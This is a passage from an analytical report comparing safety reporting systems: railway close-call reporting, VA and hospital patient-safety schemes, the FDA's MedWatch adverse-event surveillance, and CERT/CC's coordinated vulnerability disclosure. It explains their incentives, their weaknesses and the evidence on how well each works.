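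A later comparison has a similar weakness. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* cites an FRA analysis in which accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 per cent at railways in C3RS and by 3 per cent at the others. Most participants carry passengers and all volunteered, so the two groups probably differed in other ways besides their reporting systems.

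Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, looked at what railways did with the reports. They sorted 232 corrective actions by type:

| Type of corrective action | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Rules, procedures, training, supervision | 43.5% |
| Symbolic | Signs, job aids, messages to staff | 27.2% |
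| Engineering | Safer equipment, sensors, physical barriers | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | Protective clothing, proper tools, safety briefings | 13.8% |

Most of the responses were new instructions, training or signs, and fewer than one in six changed the equipment. WHO considers guidelines and one-off training relatively weak ways to change practice. Some of the training was more ambitious. CBS News describes a railway where employees act out events from the reports and instructors comment on their decisions, an exercise that other railways have since adopted.

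Multer and colleagues could not measure how the corrective actions affected safety at each railway, because most railways tracked their reports and actions only informally. Review teams also complained that reports lacked detail and were slow to arrive from NASA. But employees had high trust in NASA's confidentiality.

### Why the large freight railways held back

Both freight pilots ended without a lasting commitment, and by 2019 no dedicated freight railway belonged to C3RS. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The Secretary of Transportation wrote to the chief executives of the largest freight railways (Class I railways). Within days Jefferies (2023), the head of their trade association, replied that all seven had agreed to join C3RS.

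By August the talks over terms were stuck on what the railways called a "known event", a violation the employer already knows about without the worker's report. According to Transport Topics' *Railroads Resist Joining Safety Hotline*, the railways would protect workers who revealed something new but wanted to be free to discipline workers for known events. Jefferies argued that a worker who repeatedly filed reports just to escape punishment would turn the scheme from accident prevention into "employment protection", as FreightWaves' *Rail trade group says federal safety hotline could be misused* reports.

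This argument has some merit, because a report about a known event gives the railway less new information and the worker who files it has an obvious motive. But the worker may be the only person who can explain the mistake. The ASRS waiver covers this situation. The C3RS pilot programs had also covered minor known events, if the worker also told management without undue delay.

The FAA already withholds its waiver from recent violators, and some railways in C3RS limit how many times a worker can claim protection. Such limits seem to address much of the complaint about repeat offenders, but they would not satisfy a railway that wants to punish the first known event.

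The FRA set up a working group of railways, unions and officials to settle the terms, but disbanded it in March 2025 after nearly two years, citing an impasse. Mathews (2025), in *Confidential Reporting*, blames the railways. His account is partisan, since he heads a passengers' association, sat on the group and favoured the scheme. He writes that the railways kept warning about "repeat offenders" but never produced an example of one who had used confidential reporting to avoid legitimate discipline, a claim they could have rebutted with evidence. The railways also called C3RS slow and no better than their internal programmes. The review teams' complaints support them at least on slowness.

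Norfolk Southern started a pilot in 2024 for engineers and conductors in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke, and later added train dispatchers. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a matching pilot without naming the railway. Staff in that pilot were wary of the promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline, and many reports had too little detail to analyse easily. The pilot was due to last 12 months, the same length as earlier safety initiatives the railway had started and then dropped. The evaluators collected their information in the first nine months, so trust may have grown since.

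Few American railways take part so far. GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 23 participants among nearly 800 railways. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* had 21 entries in August 2026. Most were passenger and small freight lines, and Norfolk Southern's pilot was the only entry from a large freight railway. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would require all Class I railways and Amtrak to take part for two years.

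### NASA's system for veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and employs their staff. In May 2000 it signed an agreement with NASA to create the Patient Safety Reporting System (PSRS), and the two agencies launched it nationally in April 2002. Reporting was voluntary, and NASA removed details that could identify people or hospitals.

VA staff could use PSRS, the hospital version of ASRS, to report a patient's death or injury as well as a close call. By contrast, NASA does not protect a pilot who reports an accident to ASRS. A federal law kept PSRS reports confidential, except for those about crimes, deliberately unsafe acts or suspected abuse of patients.

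The VA National Center for Patient Safety treated PSRS as an addition to the VA's existing internal reporting system. The centre's *Confidential Reporting Systems* explains the reasoning behind both systems. Close calls are between 3 and 300 times as common as events that harm a patient, so the centre gave them the same scrutiny as actual harm.

A nurse who had nearly given the wrong drug could therefore tell her hospital or NASA. The hospital could look at the ward, the drug cupboard and the staffing that night. NASA could offer more secrecy, but once it had removed the hospital's name, it could not tell a particular ward what to fix. Instead, it sent hazard notices and quarterly newsletters throughout the VA. Reporting to NASA was most useful to staff who did not trust their managers, and the better the internal system worked, the fewer such staff there would have been.

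The department has since invested in internal reporting. By 2024 its hospitals and the military's used the same application to record errors, close calls and harm, according to the Defense Health Agency (2024). NASA still advertises PSRS, but *Patient Safety Reporting System* now describes it as "available to collaborate with both private and federal medical facilities", which reads more like an offer to new clients than a description of a busy national service.

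### Patient Safety Organizations

Hospitals outside the VA had a different fear, that a patient's lawyer could use a written analysis of a mistake as evidence. Congress responded in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 by creating a legal privilege, a rule that keeps a document out of most court proceedings.

To get the privilege, a hospital voluntarily joins a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), an outside body that meets federal criteria and appears on a government list. The hospital prepares reports and analyses for the PSO, which compares them with those of other members and sends back advice. A patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain this material, but the privilege does not cover the patient's medical record.

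A hospital writing a report may not know whether a court will later treat it as privileged. States require hospitals to keep some incident records, and in 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not withhold such records from a patient just because it had also sent them to a PSO.

Federal reviewers found that hospitals valued patient safety organisations (PSOs) but that national learning came slowly. GAO concluded in 2010 that it was too early to judge the law's effect. In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, in *Patient Safety Organizations*, found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. That finding relies on the opinions of current members, and dissatisfied hospitals tend to leave. The national database meant to combine the PSOs' data began publishing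 only in 2019, 14 years after the law was passed.

### Which features travelled

Copying NASA's methods for protecting names was easier than getting staff to trust them. Multer and colleagues found high trust in confidentiality at railways already using C3RS, but staff in the Class I pilot were still wary of it. The schemes differed mainly in what they offered reporters and who had to deal with the reports.

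| System | What the reporter gains | Who grants it | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No FAA fine or suspension | The FAA | Alerts and a public database |
| C3RS | No discipline, loss of certificate or FRA penalty | The railway and the FRA | A review team at the railway, and a public database |
| PSRS | Secrecy for the report | Congress, by law | Hazard notices and newsletters across the VA |
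| PSOs | Secrecy for the hospital's analysis | Congress, by law | The PSO, which advises the hospital |

Pilots and railway workers can avoid a penalty by filing a report. A nurse gains much less, because legal privilege keeps her report from a patient's lawyer but does not stop her hospital from disciplining her. The privilege mainly benefits the hospital, which may be enough to make hospitals join a patient safety organization (PSO), but it gives the person who saw the mistake little reason to report it.

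The number of parties that must agree to waive the penalty also matters. The FAA can waive its own fines without asking an airline. On a railway, the employer imposes much of the punishment, and the FRA's 2026 rule binds only railways that choose to join. Unions can also leave. In April 2016 an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers. CBS News reports that the unions had temporarily withdrawn from C3RS during a dispute over contracts and a strict new discipline policy. In medicine, state boards license doctors and nurses while courts decide negligence claims, so no single regulator could offer the protection the FAA offers pilots.

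Reports are easier to combine when they share a technical vocabulary. Terms such as "altitude", "runway" and "clearance" mean the same thing at every American airport, and railways have written operating rules, though these vary. Hospitals record similar events in different ways, so the PSOs needed common federal definitions before anyone could pool their data.

The railway review team is the clearest improvement on ASRS. An organisation that receives an ASRS alert can ignore it, while a C3RS team exists to examine reports and includes people who know the track. But its reach is limited. In the Class I pilot, one team found that outdated terminology was creating a hazard and corrected it at its own terminal. When evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended the change to them.

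## The FDA's MedWatch: reports from anyone, sent to the regulator

Most people who report to the FDA describe what happened to them or to a patient, such as a rash after a new tablet or an insulin pump that stopped overnight. They seldom admit a violation, so the FDA has little need for a waiver like the one pilots get.

MedWatch, which the FDA launched in 1993, covers drugs, medical devices, dietary supplements, infant formula, cosmetics and biologics (medicines made from living material). Most reports concern an adverse event, an unwanted medical problem that followed the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide for patient groups by NCATS, one of the National Institutes of Health, lists other problems people can report, including defects, treatments that do not work and labels that look alike. A pharmacist can report two similar labels,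 for example, before anyone takes the wrong drug.

### Who may report and who must

Health professionals use Form 3500, and consumers can use Form 3500B, which has plainer wording. Neither group has to report. The FDA suggests that patients take the form to their doctor, who can add details from the medical record. If the doctor declines, the patient can file alone. Reporters can tick a box to keep their names from the manufacturer.

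The FDA cannot require doctors to report because the states regulate medical practice, as the Institute of Medicine's workshop summary *Current Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2007) explains. Some doctors don't report because they fear a lawsuit. Doctors who want to report their own mistakes may prefer the confidential reporting programs for hospitals.

Form 3500A is for companies and institutions with a legal duty to report, though companies now file electronically.

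| Who | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and health professionals | Nothing, under federal law | None |
| Drug makers | Serious events that the label does not mention | 15 days |
| Drug makers | Other adverse events | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year |
| Device makers | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 if the danger calls for urgent action |
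| Hospitals and nursing homes | Deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | 10 working days |

### How a complaint becomes an official report

Suppose a man calls a drug company to ask for a refund. He mentions that he fainted after the second tablet and spent the night in hospital. He has never heard of MedWatch and does not think of this as a safety report.

If a patient faints after taking a tablet and spends a night in hospital, the company that makes the drug must treat the fainting as an adverse event. The hospital stay makes the event serious, and if the label does not mention fainting, the company has 15 days to tell the FDA. The company cannot hold the report back because it doubts that the tablet caused the fainting, since NCATS notes that nobody has to prove a cause before reporting. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report properly.

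Most drug reports reach the FDA this way. In 2014 it received 1,289,133 reports on drugs and biologics, according to the FDA's *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015). Only 34,246 of them, less than 3 per cent, came directly from the public and health professionals. A more recent figure is about 5 per cent of more than 2 million reports a year, or roughly 100,000, but it is only a rough guide because it comes from a summary of a presentation on the website Citizen Portal.

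Even so, the people who first described these events were mostly outsiders. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* counted 32.8 million drug reports in the FDA's public data on 11 March 2026, of which 48 per cent originally came from consumers and 48.8 per cent from health professionals. The FDA classifies a report by the person who described the event, even if that person told only the manufacturer.

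Because of this duty to forward complaints, a patient only has to complain to the company, whereas a reporter using ASRS or the AI channels must know that the channel exists and choose to use it. But the company then writes the official report, and it has an interest in how the event is described.

Reports also seem to lose information in the extra step. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* examined reports from two high-income countries. Those that consumers and professionals sent straight to regulators were more complete than those that came through drug companies. Professionals more often gave the patient's age and sex and how the patient took the drug, but overall, consumers' and professionals' reports were about equally complete. The FDA may therefore get better information from a form that consumers can understand than from a complaint that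 a company passes on.

### Where the reports are in 2026

For years the FDA stored reports in separate databases. The main ones were the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for drugs and biologics, and the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE) for medical devices. Vaccine reports went into a third system, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

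On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases, in which it had been processing about 6 million reports a year at an annual cost of about $37 million. It expects the change to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS opened with reports on drugs, biologics, vaccines and cosmetics, and the FDA also plans to use it for consumer complaints and whistleblowers' reports of misconduct. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the change affects how reports are stored and searched, but not who must report.

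The FDA planned to move device reports into AEMS by the end of May 2026, but accounts differ on whether it did. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System* describes the move as complete. But in July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database with monthly updates, and in October, UA.News' *In the US, 55% of summary medical device reports were filed late* described the transition as unfinished. It is therefore worth searching both AEMS and MAUDE for device reports from 2026.

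### From a report to a signal

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new risk and calls for investigation. A 2007 law directs the FDA to screen its drug database regularly for signals and publish a list of them every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is evaluating a possible risk.

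Reviewers give priority to events that are serious and unexpected. If several people have reported liver failure after taking a new drug, reviewers look at when the illness began, whether patients recovered after stopping the drug, and whether the illness returned when they started again. They also check whether higher doses made it more likely, whether the drug could plausibly damage the liver, and whether alcohol, another medicine or an existing disease could explain it.

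A single well-described case may be better evidence that a drug caused harm than a thousand reports containing only the words "liver failure". If a patient's liver fails both times she takes the drug and recovers both times she stops, coincidence is a poor explanation.

If the evidence is sound, the FDA can require a change to the label, order the company to do a study, restrict how doctors use the drug, or warn them about it. In rare cases, the drug leaves the market.

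### The proportional reporting ratio

With more than 2 million drug reports a year, reviewers also need a way to find patterns that nobody has noticed by reading. One simple method, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event with the same share for all other drugs. The counts below are invented.

| | Reports of event Y | Reports of other events | All reports |
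|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

ratio = (30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 0.03 / 0.01 = 3

Event Y's share of reports is three times as large for drug X as for other drugs. *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) suggested three conditions for a signal that are still commonly used: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance roughly one time in 20. Drug X meets all three conditions, with 30 reports, a ratio of 3 and a chi-squared value of about 39.

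The minimum number of reports matters because a ratio based on one or two reports can be very large by chance. The FDA has long used a related Bayesian method, which pulls such ratios towards 1 until more reports arrive.

The ratio is calculated from numbers of reports, not numbers of patients, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that drug X triples the risk of event Y. Suppose 100,000 people take drug X and 10 million take the other drugs, and that event Y affects one person in 1,000 in both groups. That makes 100 cases among users of drug X and 10,000 among the rest. If a television programme about drug X leads people to report 30 per cent of its cases, while they report 10 per cent of the others, the FDA receives 30 reports and 1,000 reports. Those are the counts in the table, which give a ratio of 3 even though the risk is the same in both groups.

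The ratio can also hide a danger. If users of drug X sent in 2,000 more reports about headaches, event Y's share would fall to 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1 per cent. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though just as many people had suffered event Y. A low ratio therefore does not show that a drug is safe, though a high one is still a reason to look more closely.

### Essure

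Voluntary reports led the FDA to act on Essure, a contraceptive implant. Doctors placed a small metal coil in each fallopian tube to make a woman permanently infertile without surgery. The FDA had approved the device in 2002 after trials that had no comparison group.

In the 11 years to October 2013, the FDA received 943 reports about the Essure implant. By then, women who blamed the implant for pain, bleeding and other symptoms had begun to organise on Facebook, where they encouraged one another to report. By the end of 2017 the total had reached 26,773. Most reports since 2013 were voluntary, mainly from women with the implant.

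The FDA could not tell from the reports how often Essure caused these problems. In September 2015 it asked a panel of outside experts. In 2016 it ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to compare women who had Essure with women who had been sterilised by surgery, and it added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, to the label. In April 2018 it restricted sales to doctors who went through a checklist of risks with each patient. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year, giving commercial reasons and maintaining that the device was safe.

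Interim results from the FDA-ordered study later showed more chronic pelvic pain and abnormal bleeding among women with Essure than among women who had surgery. The women's reports could not have established this by themselves, because they included nobody who had chosen surgery, but they gave the FDA a reason to use its powers.

Even so, about five years passed between the surge in reports and the end of sales, and the FDA never withdrew its approval.

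### How much goes unreported

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with other evidence of harm. In the median study, 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 per cent. A former chief counsel of the FDA said at the Institute of Medicine workshop that the agency generally assumes people report one event in ten.

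Multiplying the number of reports by ten or 16 does not reliably estimate the true number of events, because people report different kinds of events at different rates. To file a report, a doctor must suspect the drug, remember that MedWatch exists, find the form and spend time filling it in. She is more likely to do so for a strange reaction to a new drug than for a familiar one to an old drug.

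Some side effects are also hard to see. Ferric carboxymaltose, an iron treatment, can lower the phosphate in a patient's blood, but a doctor who doesn't order a blood test won't find this and so can't report it. *Ferric Carboxymaltose (FCM)–Associated Hypophosphatemia (HPP)* found 1,270 reports of the problem in FAERS between 2014 and 2023. Reports of serious cases rose from 10 to 244 a year, but clinical trials had found the problem so often that the review concludes people under-report it.

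A single doctor is unlikely to notice if a drug raises the risk of a heart attack from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, because some of her patients would have had heart attacks anyway. Alastair Wood of Vanderbilt University told the Institute of Medicine workshop that MedWatch suits rare events but misses frequent ones with large effects. For example, clinical trials rather than voluntary reports established that Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, damaged the heart.

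Insurance claims and medical records can fill part of the gap, since they also cover patients who took a drug and stayed well. The FDA searches these records through a programme called Sentinel. But the records contain only what somebody wrote down, and a patient's own report can describe a symptom that never led to a diagnosis.

### Duplicates, publicity and missing denominators

A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same event. The FDA warns that its data contain many duplicates, as well as incomplete reports and unverified claims. Three reports of one fainting fit can be mistaken for three separate cases, enough to meet the minimum in the usual test for a safety signal.

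Publicity changes who reports and what they say. After 2013, women with Essure may have reported old injuries for the first time or newly connected their symptoms with the implant. Some of those connections were probably right and others wrong, but the number of reports does not show which.

Faster publication could strengthen this effect. The FDA used to release drug reports every quarter but began to publish them daily in 2025. Mondaq's *FDA in Flux* (2026) warns that patients may abandon an important medicine after reading about deaths it did not cause, and that lawyers may build cases on the figures. It also accepts that outsiders may find a real danger sooner. A warning on a dashboard will not stop people from misreading a high report count, but daily publication still seems worth the risk, since a researcher who waits three months for data cannot warn anyone in the meantime.

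As in aviation, calculating a rate requires a denominator, here the number of people who used the product, which the FDA's reports do not supply. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examined 1,016 adverse events involving magnetic rods that surgeons implant to straighten children's spines. The manufacturer did not say how many children had received the rods. An earlier source put the figure at 3,000 patients by May 2019, and the study assumed another 3,000 after that, which gives about one event for every six children.

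If 6,000 children had received the rods after May 2019, instead of the assumed 3,000, there would have been one event for every nine children. Most children have two rods, so the rate per rod would be about half the rate per child. Some children may also have had several events and others none. Reading the reports more carefully would not settle these questions, but the manufacturer could clear up how many children received the rods by publishing its sales.

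### When manufacturers report late or in bulk

A system that depends on manufacturers for reports is also subject to their delays. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of about 4.4 million reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that device makers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Makers filed 71 per cent within 30 days and 13.6 per cent late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports.

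Reports on high-risk devices were the most likely to be late. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

A company may file late reports because it is correcting an earlier mistake, not because it withheld complaints. BD, which makes infusion pumps, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in 2020. If so, BD had earlier failed to recognise these events as reportable. Reporting them late is better than not reporting them, but it still delayed the FDA in learning about them.

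Summary reports, in which a company describes many events at once, have been more controversial. For decades the FDA let some device makers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, which kept serious injuries out of public view. It ended that programme in 2019, citing public transparency. Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the agency then continued the practice through exemptions it never made public.

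Zhou and colleagues studied the summary reports that followed. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) gives their main findings:

- Companies filed 6,308 summary reports between July 2019 and June 2025, covering 159,503 events.
- High-risk devices accounted for 91 per cent of the events.
- In 57 per cent of the reports, the company identified no problem with the device or its use.
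- Companies filed 55 per cent after the 30-day deadline.
- In 423 reports, the company entered "1" as the number of events when there were more, which hid 11,902 events from any simple count.

Summaries can make sense when a well-understood part fails a thousand times in the same way, because a thousand separate forms would add little and take up reviewers' time. The FDA has a public programme that lets companies summarise certain malfunctions. But a summary should state accurately how many events it covers, and outsiders need to know which companies may send them, because a hidden exemption removes the main check on whether the FDA granted it wisely.

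Even when reporting is mandatory, individual reports can be too incomplete for an investigator to use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports in MAUDE on devices that use AI or machine learning and found extensive gaps in basic fields.

### A regulator that also approves the products

The main argument for sending reports to the FDA is that it can order a company to act, as it did with Essure. It also holds the original trial data and can inspect the factory, so it can investigate a report in ways an outside body usually cannot.

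However, the FDA, which receives these reports, also decided that the product was safe enough to sell, and a serious signal may suggest that the decision was wrong. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee in 2004 that the staff who had approved a drug were often the greatest obstacle to dealing with its dangers.

This conflict is real but easy to overstate. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, so discovering it after approval need not embarrass anyone. The conflict is worse when the early evidence was weak, as it was for Essure, because if the FDA acts on the reports, it admits that it should have asked for more evidence.

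Industry fees add a second conflict. They pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget and a larger share of its work on drugs. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates terms with industry that include targets for the speed of reviews. The FDA's performance report on device fees tracks how long decisions take (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). An agency with firm targets for approval and looser ones for surveillance will tend to put its effort into approval. The fees don't reward approval directly, since a company owes the fee for reviewing a drug whether or not the FDA approves it.

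Several safeguards limit these conflicts. The drug safety office is separate from the office that approves new drugs, though both belong to the same centre. The FDA can consult outside experts on its Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee. The 2007 law requires the FDA to publish potential signals and gives it more power to demand studies and new labels. Outsiders can search the reports themselves.

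Critics argue that the FDA still uses its powers too little. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, says the agency rarely forces a recall and relies on reporting that manufacturers control. The rarity of forced recalls is weak evidence on its own, since a company that expects an order may recall its product voluntarily. The complaint that manufacturers control the reporting has better support, given the late reports and hidden exemptions.

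Reports would still be needed even if approval were stricter. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved over the past decade were later subject to serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The recalled devices had no consistent features that would have let reviewers identify them in advance.

One answer to the conflict would be to send the reports to an independent body and leave enforcement with the FDA, much as NASA and the FAA divide the work in aviation. That would help most if people were afraid to report to the regulator, which is not the main problem here. It would also put another organisation between the reports and the agency that can act on them. Patients would probably gain more from complete public data, publicly disclosed exemptions and a separate group of experts entitled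 to question the FDA's decisions.

MedWatch needs people to read the reports it receives. In 2005 about five FDA employees, with help from contractors, handled their intake. The number of drug reports quadrupled between 2004 and 2014, and according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace*, the workforce had not grown to match. In October 2026 the FDA's device centre was still trying to replace staff after job cuts the year before, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

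## The CERT Coordination Center: an intermediary between finders and software makers

Unlike the FDA, CERT/CC cannot order a company to act, so it relies on persuasion and on a date for publication.

### A response to an early internet worm

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and severely slowed thousands of computers. The people trying to stop it had trouble sharing what they learned, partly because many had disconnected their machines. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, responded by funding a permanent point of contact at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute is a federally funded research and development center, so the university runs it but the government, chiefly the Defense Department, pays for most of its work.

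The new centre's original charter was to help experts communicate and serve as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. CERT/CC says much of that charter is still central to its mission. Its sponsor for this work is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and advises private companies on defending theirs.

An outside body can also give advice that a software maker would not. In 2004, CERT/CC responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by suggesting that people use a different one, which was controversial at the time.

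### One case, from report to public note

A computer can store the letter é as a single character or as an e followed by an accent. Apple's file system treats the two spellings as the same file name, but several programs compared names byte by byte and treated them as different. Suppose a programmer tells a packaging tool to leave out "clés.txt", a file that holds her passwords. If the name on her disk uses the other spelling, the tool doesn't recognise it and includes the passwords in the package she publishes. CERT/CC published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) after a security researcher, Tomas Illuminati, reported the problem.

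Reporters normally begin with CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. They describe the product, the weakness and what an attacker would need, and can attach a file that demonstrates the weakness. A reporter may use a pseudonym and a throwaway email address. Unless she objects, CERT/CC gives her contact details to the software makers and credits her in anything it publishes. She can add comments that CERT/CC will keep from the makers and the public.

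These defaults suit professional researchers, who usually want credit, but they are riskier for someone who fears a lawsuit and overlooks the settings. CERT/CC cannot offer her a waiver or stop a maker from suing, so a false name may be her best protection. But CERT/CC may then have no way to reach her, as its *What should I do if a reporter is not responding* explains, and the makers may have to work without the person who understands the flaw best.

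CERT/CC then decides whether to take the case. It considers whether the flaw affects several makers and whether a dispute needs a mediator. It also considers whether the maker has stopped replying, typically for about two weeks, or has fixed a critical flaw without clearly documenting the fix. Other factors are whether the flaw could cause national or worldwide damage and whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous.

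The next step is to establish that the flaw is real and new. CISA handles cases in a similar way, with help from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026), written by the leader of the laboratory's team, describes how analysts search earlier cases and existing CVE identifiers before they open a new case. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international system that gives each publicly listed vulnerability a unique number, so that makers, customers and scanning programs can identify the same flaw.

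Finding every affected software maker was harder than in most cases because the flaw came from a common programming habit rather than one shared piece of code. CERT/CC notified Apple on 20 May 2026, two Apache groups a week later, the makers of the Dart programming language on 10 June, and the company behind Deno, a tool for running programs, on 26 June, 37 days after Apple. Illuminati had also dealt with Deno directly through GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

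During the embargo, makers and finders can discuss a case privately on VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC built in 2020. CERT/CC asks each maker for a statement and a status, such as "affected" or "not affected". Makers or other authorised bodies assign CVE identifiers, sometimes several for one case. Not every report receives an identifier, and a flaw can have one even if no fix exists.

CERT/CC published its note on 16 November, with identifiers for flaws in four products. One of the products, the packaging tool setuptools, already had a fix in version 83.0.0. The note lists Apple as not affected. It also includes an objection from the Apache Commons project, so readers can judge the dispute for themselves. The project refused to call the finding a vulnerability in its library because the danger would arise in other people's code.

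The status list is less helpful for Deno. CERT/CC listed it as "Unknown", although the same note gives a CVE identifier for a flaw in Deno and links to the advisory. "Unknown" seems to mean that CERT/CC had no formal answer from the company, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that nobody knew whether the product was vulnerable.

The whole case took 180 days from the first notice, four times CERT/CC's default of 45.

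### Why makers answer

Suppose a repair would cost a company $50,000 in engineers' time, and that it would lose $300,000 in business if the flaw became public before a fix was ready. These figures are invented. The company saves money by fixing the flaw now if

probability of early publication × loss from publication > cost of the repair

If the company sees only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will reveal the flaw, its expected loss is $30,000, and it will be tempted to wait. Its customers bear the rest of the risk without knowing it. Once CERT/CC sets a date, publication becomes almost certain and the expected loss rises towards $300,000. In this example, the company should start work on a fix once it thinks the chance of disclosure is above one in six.

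The threat works only if makers believe it. If a coordinator always granted more time, makers would soon stop taking its deadlines seriously, but refusing every extension would push them into releasing bad fixes. CERT/CC let the macOS case run to 180 days, but it also publicly lists the makers that sent no statement.

CISA has a weaker 45-day rule. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows the agency to publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, even if no fix exists, when the maker does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable. CERT/CC starts from 45 days for every maker, whether or not the maker cooperates.

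*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known test of whether publication speeds up repairs. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that also published vulnerabilities, and estimated the chance that a maker that had not yet released a fix would do so at any given moment. Disclosure made this nearly two and a half times as likely. For example, raising a maker's chance of releasing a fix from a steady 1 per cent a day to a steady 2.5 per cent would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

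Makers also fixed more severe flaws faster, and took longer when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and change, released fixes faster than companies with closed code.

Disclosure was not randomized, so differences between the flaws may explain some of the effect. For example, a flaw that is easy to find may become public early and also be easy to fix. The data date from the early 2000s, before most makers could update their products automatically. The study also measured when makers released fixes, not when customers later installed them. Still, it is hard to attribute all of an effect this large to differences between the flaws, and the evidence is stronger than any available for the effect of an ASRS alert.

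### Does publication help attackers?

Publishing a flaw helps attackers find it. If the maker has no fix, customers' only defence may be to switch the product off, which a hospital or a power station often cannot do. The maker's delay then harms its customers, who did nothing to cause it.

Defenders of deadlines reply that attackers may already know about a flaw. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, released fixes for two serious flaws. Hacktron's *October's Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* reports that four days earlier Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them on decoy computers it uses to watch attackers. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned the details. Customers were in danger during those four days, and most had no way of knowing.

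Releasing a fix without explanation is not safe either, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) examined attacks on decoy computers. Attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined after a software maker fixed an unpublished flaw, but fell after it fixed one that was already public.

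Both sides therefore have some evidence. Publication helps some attackers, but a maker that never faces it has less reason to hurry and will take longer to fix the next flaw. The case for a deadline is strongest when users can protect themselves, for instance by turning off one feature, and weakest when a device has no workaround and needs a visit from a technician. A default deadline with room for exceptions seems a reasonable compromise, provided the coordinator does not grant them to every maker that asks.

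### When one flaw affects many makers

When many software makers use the same faulty part, each additional maker that learns of the flaw increases the chance of a leak. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 82 per cent with ten makers and 36 per cent with 50.

News of a security weakness can leak even if nobody talks. In 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other companies about Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in the processors inside most computers. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early after outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the public code of the Linux operating system.

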